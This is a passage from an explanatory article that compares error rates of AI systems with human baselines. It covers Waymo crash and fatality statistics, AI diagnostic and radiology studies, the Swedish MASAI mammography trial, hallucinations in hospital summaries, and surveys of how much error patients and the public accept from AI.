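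No other driverless company provides enough mileage data for a similar comparison. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ended driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that the IIHS researchers considered reportable or possibly reportable. Without its mileage, nobody can tell whether that was better or worse than Waymo's 64. IIHS (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location, and Axios reports that Waymo supports better reporting. Until companies report this data, Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are.

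Some critics want driverless cars compared with a different group of human drivers. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, whom its cars would replace. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. It had concluded that Waymo had 1.5 times as many crashes per mile that killed or seriously injured someone (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*).

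An opinion article in City Journal explains what probably went wrong. The figures for professional drivers apparently counted only life-threatening or disabling injuries as "serious". Of the 16 crashes with deaths or serious injuries in those figures, 15 were fatal, whereas New York drivers as a whole had about 13 serious-injury crashes for every fatal one. The argument is convincing, although two of Waymo's three such crashes at the time were also fatal, and three crashes are too few to interpret.

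Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging but still recommends comparing it with that of professional drivers. That is a sensible baseline for a city deciding whether to replace those drivers, but Waymo says no public source gives professional drivers' crashes and mileage in enough detail for this comparison.

### Failures that are not crashes

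A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing software meant to fix the problem. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents don't count toward its crash rate.

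Another gap is that neither Waymo's crash comparison nor the IIHS study covers freeways, so a good record on city streets could not have revealed the cars' problems with freeway construction zones. AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* lists 13 Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off its freeways in November after further encounters with construction zones.

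Other failures involve stopping. According to a passenger's account cited by Understanding AI, a Waymo braked abruptly at the edge of its Miami service area in March 2026 and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes. Another ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while the car was moving, and stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI also reports that in April 2026, cars from the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways. A fault in shared software or communications can stop a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers break down one at a time. Such correlated errors would barely affect a crash rate averaged over many ordinary days.

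Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway-safety officials, replied to such criticism in Smart Cities Dive that the public should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right that one incident doesn't show how often a failure happens, and human drivers also pass school buses and block roads. But for many of these failures, there are no public data on how often human drivers commit them, and crash data don't measure this. Cities could collect such data for school buses by using cameras to count separately the Waymos and the human drivers that illegally pass each stopped bus.

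### Why deaths are hard to compare

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are so rare that even 271 million miles are barely enough to study them. When a fleet has had no fatal crashes, statisticians can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

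The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports 36,640 American road deaths in 2025. If Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles, as in 2022, that is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 87 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 262 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Waymo would just have passed this test if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash.

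At least two fatal crashes in the period and cities of Waymo's comparison involved its cars. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. The crash killed someone in another car and also involved an empty Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, and another car then struck him. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas that August, but it falls outside the comparison's period and cities.

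With two fatal crashes, the number in the formula rises from 3 to 6.3, and the upper limit becomes 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The IIHS records are a better baseline than the national death rate, which is half that limit but includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles. The IIHS records contain 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes instead of two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do this well about 6 percent of the time, so the record is encouraging but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard.

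Both crashes could reasonably be excluded, since Waymo's cars apparently caused neither, but the human baseline would then also have to exclude drivers who were not to blame. With no Waymo crashes counted, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles. If blameless drivers were half of the human total, the human rate would also fall to 1.1, and the comparison would still be inconclusive.

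In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it was 20 percent better would take about 11 billion miles, because chance can easily hide a small difference. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites their conclusion that regulators will need other measures besides direct comparisons.

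A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone can judge its effect on deaths. If its current rate continued, it would have about seven fatal crashes by then, compared with 22 for human drivers over the same distance, which would be a clear difference. But Waymo keeps changing its software, so only part of that record would come from the version then on the road.

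Data on less severe crashes give clearer results sooner. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with deaths or serious injuries, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even the upper limit for three events, about 7.8, is 87 percent below 58. Deaths may not fall by as much, because fast, violent crashes that other drivers cause may be much harder for a robotaxi to avoid.

### The average driver and the attentive one

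Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than people does not make a driverless car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That average is the right baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a weak standard for how well a car ought to drive, since nobody thinks occasional drunk driving is acceptable. Waymo says its crash comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough, which it assesses separately before release.

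Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because there is no record of how many miles people drive in that state. If they crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's 82 percent advantage in injury crashes would shrink to 64 percent, and the 68 percent advantage in the IIHS study to 36 percent. It is easier to compare Waymo with people driving newer cars. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

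For individual crashes, Waymo uses a computer model of a driver who is always sober and looking at the danger, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). The model starts from a reconstruction of the moments before a crash, assumes a human response time, and calculates whether this driver would have avoided the collision and, if not, how fast they would have hit. Real people cannot keep up that level of attention, so the model is a stricter baseline than the average driver.

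The company used such a model after one of its cars struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The difference matters because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6. But the estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and the National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into the crash.

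The comparison also assumes that the imaginary driver was going as fast as the Waymo, so it tests how quickly each would react but not whether either should have been going slower. Children were arriving at school, and the crash happened 40 feet outside a zone with a limit of 15 miles per hour. A car's braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed. If the Waymo braked steadily, the distance it took to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have been enough to stop completely from about 15.9 miles per hour (√(17² − 6²)). At 15 miles per hour, with the child stepping out at the same point, it would probably have stopped in time.

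Such choices may matter more than attention. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) estimated that better perception and freedom from impairment would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, developers would have to program cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. An attentive driver who reacts well is therefore an incomplete standard, because a careful driver would also have slowed down before the child appeared.

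## Medical trials and reader studies

A wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed because the patient may recover anyway, see a different doctor or die without anyone looking for the real cause. Estimates of how often doctors err therefore depend on how closely researchers look and on what they count as an error.

In 2014 Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated that about 5 percent of American adults who get outpatient care, or 12 million people a year, receive a wrong or late diagnosis. They counted only cases in which the doctor already had enough evidence to reach the right diagnosis or to investigate further. *DxDirector*, a paper about an AI diagnostic system, gives a misdiagnosis rate of nearly 20 percent for clinical practice. Singh's estimate is the better baseline because it uses an explicit definition of an error, while *DxDirector* mentions its figure only in passing.

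Radiologists' errors are easier to count because someone else can read the same image again. *The practice of radiology needs to change*, by Maskell, a former president of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, puts their error rate at 3 to 5 percent in daily practice and 20 to 30 percent for complex scans such as CT and MRI. Maskell calculates that at least 1 million of the roughly 40 million reports issued in England each year contain an error, though most of these errors do no harm.

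The daily rate also depends on how many images are normal. Suppose 10 of every 100 images are abnormal, and a radiologist misses 3 of those 10 but raises no false alarms. The error rate is then 3 percent for all the images but 30 percent for the abnormal ones. Researchers often use a larger share of abnormal images in their tests than radiologists see in daily work, so a radiologist can have a much higher error rate on a test than on the job.

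Doctors discovered largely by accident how unreliable their X-ray readings were. According to Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, American researchers in the 1940s wanted to know which type of chest X-ray was best for finding tuberculosis. They reported in 1947 that no type was clearly better, but that their five expert readers often disagreed. That report and a follow-up in 1949 showed that readers differed from each other in about 30 percent of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20 percent. Researchers in other countries found similar problems. In Wales, readers could not agree on which coal miners had enough lung damage to qualify for compensation.

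Disagreement between readings gives a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right answer. If a reader calls the same film normal on Monday and abnormal on Friday, one of the two readings must be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who changes 20 percent of their answers is wrong at least 10 percent of the time, averaged over the two readings.

### When doctors decide what is correct

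Because experts disagree, testers need a way to decide which reading is right, and many ask more senior experts. *Identifying the diagnostic utility of artificial intelligence for elbow effusion detection* (Chow, Elias and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies in which AI and doctors looked for fluid in the elbow joint, which can be the only visible sign of a fracture. The AI had a sensitivity of 92.7 percent and a specificity of 97.8 percent, compared with 94.8 and 96.8 percent for the doctors. Neither difference was statistically significant. In two of the studies, the ground truth was one senior radiologist's reading. In the other two, it was the reading of two senior radiologists, with a third to break ties.

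No AI system can beat a panel of doctors when the panel's answers are used as the answer key. Suppose the panel reads 100 X-rays and gets 4 wrong. An AI system that reads all 100 correctly will score 96 percent, while one that repeats the panel's 4 mistakes and reads the rest correctly will score 100 percent. An AI system can still beat other doctors on such a test, but that only shows that it agrees with the panel more often than they do.

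The ground truth may even depend on the AI being tested. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* (Ramadanov, John and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with an experienced surgeon on 1,145 wrist X-rays, using the hospital radiologists' reports as the ground truth. The AI agreed with the reports about 95 percent of the time, roughly as often as the surgeon did. But the hospital was already using the software, which attached its findings to a copy of each X-ray for any doctor involved to see. If the radiologists looked at those findings before writing their reports, the AI influenced the reports that the researchers used to grade it.

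A biopsy avoids this problem because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. If the tissue contains cancer, an AI system that flagged cancer was right even if every radiologist disagreed. However, doctors rarely biopsy people whose scans look normal, so biopsies alone can't show how many cancers everyone missed. To find those, researchers have to follow the patients and count the cancers that appear later.

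### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science* and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for doctors who could consult reference materials. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors scored 47 percent.

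*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model held the case file and revealed only what the participant asked for. If someone ordered a test that was not in the file, this model invented a plausible result, because saying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

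MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one and a third objects to expensive tests. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated a nerve disorder and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

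The reference answer in each hard case was the published diagnosis, so the AI could score higher than the doctors taking part. Another language model judged whether each answer was close enough to that diagnosis. Nori and colleagues had doctors check 112 of these judgments. These doctors disagreed with only five, usually because the model had been too strict, so grading errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the AI and the doctors who took part.

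The doctors' working conditions matter more. In the 2025 version, 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists worked alone through a text chat and averaged about 12 minutes per case. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines and online medical sources, partly because the published cases were online. The doctors got 20 percent of cases right, and the best of them got 41 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors in the *Science* study scored 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and online references. The AI scored almost four times as high as the doctors without references and a little over twice as high as those with them.

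The *Science* study did not include teams of specialists. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer usually refers the patient to a specialist and isn't expected to identify it alone. Nori and colleagues ask whether they should compare AI with individual doctors or with a whole hospital. A generalist working alone is a fair baseline for a remote clinic with no specialists nearby, but too weak for a large teaching hospital.

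The hard cases also included no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Their absence could favour a system that looks for rare diseases. Most people who bruise easily do not have scurvy, and a doctor who investigated every bruise thoroughly would order many useless tests. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and on those the AI's lead was still large, at 33 percentage points compared with 47 on the hard cases. No real patient's treatment depended on the answers in either set.

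Another study used records of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for doctors. The study had 76 cases, so the difference is about nine patients. The model also relied on notes from staff who had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. Microsoft plans to have real patients talk to MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently.

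### X-rays that AI and radiologists get wrong

In a reader study, people and AI interpret the same set of images, so researchers can see whether both fail on the same ones. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial AI tool and 26 newly qualified radiologists on ten mock versions of a British radiology exam. Each exam had 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and candidates had to get at least 27 right to pass.

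The tool could not interpret 41 of the 300 images. It got 79.5 percent of the others right and passed two of the ten exams. The radiologists averaged 84.8 percent on the same images. If the 41 images count as errors, as they would for a human candidate, the tool's accuracy falls to 68.7 percent.

More than 90 percent of the radiologists were correct on each of 148 images, and the AI got 14 of those wrong. Most radiologists misread another 20 images, and the AI got 10 of those right. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, it would have been right about 80 percent of the time in both groups. Instead it was right on 91 percent of the images radiologists found easy and 50 percent of those they found hard. The AI was therefore more likely to misread the hard images, but it also misread some that almost all the radiologists read correctly.

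Those 14 errors could be especially harmful in an emergency department at night, where a junior doctor might rely on the tool because no radiologist is available. The 10 successes suggest that it could be a useful second reader if doctors could tell when to trust it. Twenty images are too few to estimate that benefit well, and newer tools may fail on different images. The reference answers came from two senior radiologists and, where available, follow-up scans, so some of the AI's apparent errors could be mistakes in those answers.

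The exam also made the tool's false alarms look less important than they would be in a clinic. The tool had the same sensitivity as the radiologists, 84 percent, but its specificity was 75 percent, compared with their 87 percent. If 1,000 patients had X-rays and 100 of them had an abnormality, the tool and the radiologists would each find about 84 of the 100. But the tool would raise about 223 false alarms and the radiologists about 114, and false alarms can cause unnecessary worry and follow-up work.

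### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can show what happens to patients when a clinic uses AI, and how doctors react to it. The largest such trial in breast screening is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI and later excluded 19.

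In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a safeguard that researchers were recommending for X-rays in the 1950s. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara first rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. The trial therefore compared radiologists who had AI with pairs of radiologists who didn't, and it did not test AI alone.

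The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram but missed, and others grew too quickly for any reader to find. Either way, the later diagnosis is a ground truth that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of the original image.

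In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, wrote that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 percent. The trial does not establish a reduction, because chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

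There is stronger evidence that AI helped radiologists find cancers at the screening itself. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Kohli also cites earlier reports from the trial that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and increased the number of cancers found by 29 percent.

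It is less clear how much the women gained from the extra detections. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the extra cancers were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Finding those early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

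Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, emphasises that invasive interval cancers were 16 percent less common with AI. That would be a more important benefit than finding slow-growing tumours, but the figure is based on 75 cases with AI and 89 without, and Gommers and colleagues reported it only descriptively. Longer follow-up could show whether fewer women develop advanced cancer or die of it, but by then clinics will probably be using much newer software than the trial did.

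### How much worse a system can be and still pass

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a chosen amount, called the margin. Researchers call the new method non-inferior if the worst value in the confidence interval for the difference between the methods falls within the margin.

The margin in MASAI was 20 percent, so the interval-cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it. For every 100,000 women, that allows up to about 35 more interval cancers than the 176 that occurred without AI. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the AI passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15 percent.

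The researchers who design a trial choose its margin, and should do so before seeing any results. They can't work it out from statistics, because the margin is how much extra harm would be acceptable in return for some other benefit. In MASAI, one such benefit was saving radiologists' time. A clinic with a severe shortage of radiologists might reasonably accept a wider margin than one that can already have every mammogram read twice, and patients might choose a different margin from either clinic.

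A system can pass even when the trial shows that it is worse than doctors. Suppose 2,000 people with cancer have their scans read by doctors, who find 90 percent of the cancers, and another 2,000 have theirs read by AI, which finds 88 percent. The researchers have set a margin of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/2,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/2,000) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percentage point.

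The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 2-point difference, so the AI is between about 0.1 and 3.9 points worse. Since 3.9 is less than the 5-point margin, the AI is non-inferior. But the whole interval is above zero, so the trial also shows that the AI misses more cancers than the doctors do. If the AI replaced the doctors for 10,000 patients with cancer, it would miss about 200 more cases.

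The loss can also grow from one product to the next. If a second system is 2 points worse than the first and a third is 2 points worse than the second, each could pass a trial against the system before it. The third would find 84 percent of cancers, 6 points below the doctors' rate. Comparing it with the original doctors would reveal the decline, but clinics may no longer have enough doctors reading scans without AI for that comparison.

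"Non-inferior" is a weaker claim than meeting the parity standard, because it allows the system to make more errors than people do. It is stronger than "not significantly different", the result for elbow X-rays, because a small study can have too little data to detect a difference. In Chow's analysis, the confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity ran from 75 to 98 percent, so the AI could have been much worse than the doctors.

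### Errors in clinical notes

Doctors also use AI to summarise patients' records, where errors are harder to define than a missed tumour. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on a summarising tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital group. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79 percent of them as hallucinations.

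The 12 percent refers to individual statements, not whole summaries. The average summary contained about 60 statements, and the detector flagged about seven of them.

The detector also makes mistakes. Bodanki and colleagues compared its results with doctors' judgements on 295 statements from five summaries and found differences on about nine (3 percent). If the detector erred that often on the full set, the true hallucination rate could be between about 9 and 15 percent, depending on whether it mostly flagged correct statements or missed false ones. The real uncertainty is larger because five summaries are a small sample.

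The tool drew on an average of only 5.8 percent of each patient's notes, but hospital notes repeat a great deal, and a short summary has to leave most of them out. The tool's inconsistency is a clearer problem. Of 385 pairs of summaries it wrote for the same patients, only 38 percent had the same meaning. Doctors might also emphasise different facts on different days, as the X-ray readers of the 1940s did, but to measure that, a study would have to ask them to summarise the same records twice.

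Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a study by Christopher Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two doctors graded summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or an AI model had written them. They rated the two about equally for overall quality, but found an average of 2.9 errors in each AI summary and 1.8 in each doctor's summary, counting omissions as well as false statements. The AI would therefore meet a standard of parity with doctors if it were based on overall quality, but not if it were based on the number of errors.

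In a ten-week Stanford pilot that TechTarget describes, 11 hospital doctors received AI drafts each night and could decide whether to use them. According to epocrates, omissions were the most common problem, followed by factual mistakes, and invented content was rare. Many omissions concerned events after the AI had written its draft, or test results stored outside the notes it could read. Such omissions are easier to fix than a model's tendency to invent things, since a hospital can update the draft before the patient leaves and connect the missing records.

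Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to check an AI-written draft, but the doctor may check it less carefully if it is well written. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written summaries of hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that, across 100 admissions, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by doctors, while senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. The junior doctors may have trusted the AI's polished writing too much, though some of the remaining errors may have been hard to spot.

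Fewer edits therefore don't show that a draft is more accurate, even though they save time. A better test would compare the final summaries doctors sign, written with and without AI, against the full patient record.

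## Surveys of how much error people accept

The researchers who designed the Swedish mammography trial chose how many extra cancers AI could miss and still pass. Patients and doctors might choose a different number, and several surveys have asked for their views. People usually say they want AI to make fewer errors than humans do, but how many fewer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

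### Limits for medical AI

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire in spring 2025 to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 adults from the general population in Sweden. The researchers described three medical tasks and how well people currently perform them, then asked how many cases an AI system should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

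In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need urgent referral. The nurse catches 84 of every 100 emergencies. Doctors wanted AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need urgent referral, and both groups wanted AI to refer no more than 50. The pattern was similar in the other tasks, which involved sore throats and signs of a heart attack on an ECG.

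Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain and 100 of them are emergencies. The survey's figures would then mean:

| | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals | All referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 16 | 594 | 678 |
| AI at the doctors' limits | 5 | 450 | 545 |
| AI at the public's limits | 0 | 450 | 550 |

To meet the public's limits, an AI would have to find every emergency while referring 128 fewer people than the nurse. A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Rasmus Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI system that never misses a disease is easy to build: "just make it say that everyone is sick!" But people answering the questionnaire could demand fewer errors of both kinds without accepting a trade-off. No test could prove that a system meets the public's limit on missed emergencies. By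 the rule of three, a system that caught 300 emergencies in a row could still have a miss rate of 1 percent.

Only 45 percent of the doctors and 31 percent of the public replied, so the results may not represent either group well. The results also don't establish a double standard, because they compare what people demand of AI with what a nurse achieves, and someone who wants AI to catch all 100 emergencies may want the nurse to catch them all too.

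*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of radiology staff, including secretaries, at the researchers' Copenhagen hospital. The researchers ran it after an AI tool for diagnosing knee arthritis misjudged its first patient there. At a morning meeting in February 2022, they asked staff how often radiologists and radiographers "may" make mistakes when reporting on knee arthritis, then asked the same about AI models. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3 percent from their colleagues and 6.8 percent from AI.

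In an earlier test, the tool had an error rate of 13 percent, and human readers had rates of 10 to 14 percent. The staff's limit for their colleagues was therefore close to the human rate, while their limit for AI was about half the tool's rate. But the poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about people first. The researchers also excluded one person who would have accepted error rates of 30 percent from people and 80 percent from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap between the two limits from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points.

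Other doctors hold AI to a standard that most of their colleagues would not meet. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3 percent said that AI should match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist before doctors use it to support diagnosis.

### How people judge driverless cars

The best-known figures on driving come from *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), which reports three studies with 4,566 participants in total. In the first, 1,745 Americans used a slider to say how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average, defined in the question as avoiding 10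 percent of the accidents that average drivers have.

The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do, and the median answer was 66 percent. Anyone who believes this has a reason to demand a very safe self-driving car. They expect to have 34 accidents for every 100 that average drivers have, while a car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver would have 90. Even a car that halved the accident rate would seem more dangerous to them than driving themselves.

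The 66 percent figure doesn't prove that people overrate themselves, because a few bad drivers can raise the average. Suppose 10 of 100 drivers cause 60 accidents and the other 90 cause 40. If everyone drove like those 90, there would be about 44 accidents instead of 100, so most drivers could truthfully say that 56 percent of accidents would disappear. In their second study, Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many respondents must have been wrong.

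Distrust of algorithms further raises the level of safety people demand. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. In the third study, 1,925 people recruited online wanted, on average, a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent. They expected better-than-average driving from people too, and distrust of the machine added about 11 points.

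That study also tested whether people would demand less if they rated their own driving lower. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate themselves, and gave driving as one example. These participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but the researchers detected no change in what they demanded of self-driving cars.

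In the first two studies, people who rated their own driving highly also demanded more from self-driving cars. But some people may choose high numbers on any slider, which would link the two answers even if neither caused the other. The experiment, which is better evidence about causes, suggests that correcting people's opinion of their own driving would do little to make them accept driverless cars. A passenger's own driving also matters less when the alternative to a driverless car is a taxi.

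The 11 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that many people may have misread the first study's slider as a ranking. Those people would have taken "10" to mean a car safer than only a tenth of drivers, and refusing to ride in it would be sensible. The answers were also hypothetical. The third study took place in May 2018, when very few Americans had ridden in a driverless car. People who have since ridden in one may answer differently.

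### Why people forgive doctors more readily

Surveys of how much error people accept rarely show their reasons. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was testing AI as an extra reader of mammograms. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they saw making mistakes as human. Most thought that medical technology should not make mistakes, and asked why a hospital would introduce AI that did. A few said that neither people nor machines can be right every time.

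Two women reasoned instead that a radiologist who has a bad day may miss a few cancers, but a faulty AI system could repeat its mistake systematically. Such correlated errors are a stronger reason to be strict with AI than the saying that to err is human, because they can harm many patients before anyone notices. Hospitals therefore need to look for groups of similar cases that the system gets wrong.

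Some people may also feel betrayed when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded more damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. For every 10,000 people vaccinated, they would accept 100 more failures to avoid one case of direct harm. Whether that is reasonable depends on how serious the harm is, but the results suggest why promises that driverless cars will save lives could make people angrier when one kills someone.

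The interviewers had asked the women whether a cancer missed by AI would be different from one missed by a doctor, which may have encouraged them to draw a distinction. Only 16 of the 63 women invited took part, and most had great trust in Swedish healthcare. All 16 would still accept AI if at least one radiologist also read the images. Other studies have found the same condition. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies. In one of them, 50 Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening if it performed well and people remained involved.

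### When people have to make trade-offs

When a survey asks only for a limit on errors, people can demand a perfect machine without giving anything up. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, made respondents choose between imperfect options. Macular disease damages the centre of the retina, and doctors use regular scans to decide whether some patients need more treatment. Through a British charity's newsletter, they asked people to rank 13 ways of reading these scans. The options varied in their error rate (5, 10 or 20 percent), how soon the result arrived, whether a person or AI read the scan first, and whether a person, AI or nobody checked that reading.

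The researchers used the 181 completed rankings to estimate how desirable each feature was. The differences between their average scores show how much each change was worth to the respondents:

| Change | Gain in desirability |
|---|---|
| A human checker instead of none | 2.55 |
| An AI checker instead of none | 2.39 |
| A 5 percent error rate instead of 20 percent | 1.79 |
| A result in one day instead of four | 0.49 |
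| A human first reader instead of AI | 0.02 |

A second check and a lower error rate mattered far more to people than whether a person or an AI read the scan first. On these averages, people preferred a scan with a 20 percent error rate and a human check to one with a 5 percent error rate and no check. This makes sense if the 20 percent refers only to the first reading and the checker catches most of the errors. If it is the error rate after the check, they would be accepting more errors in exchange for reassurance.

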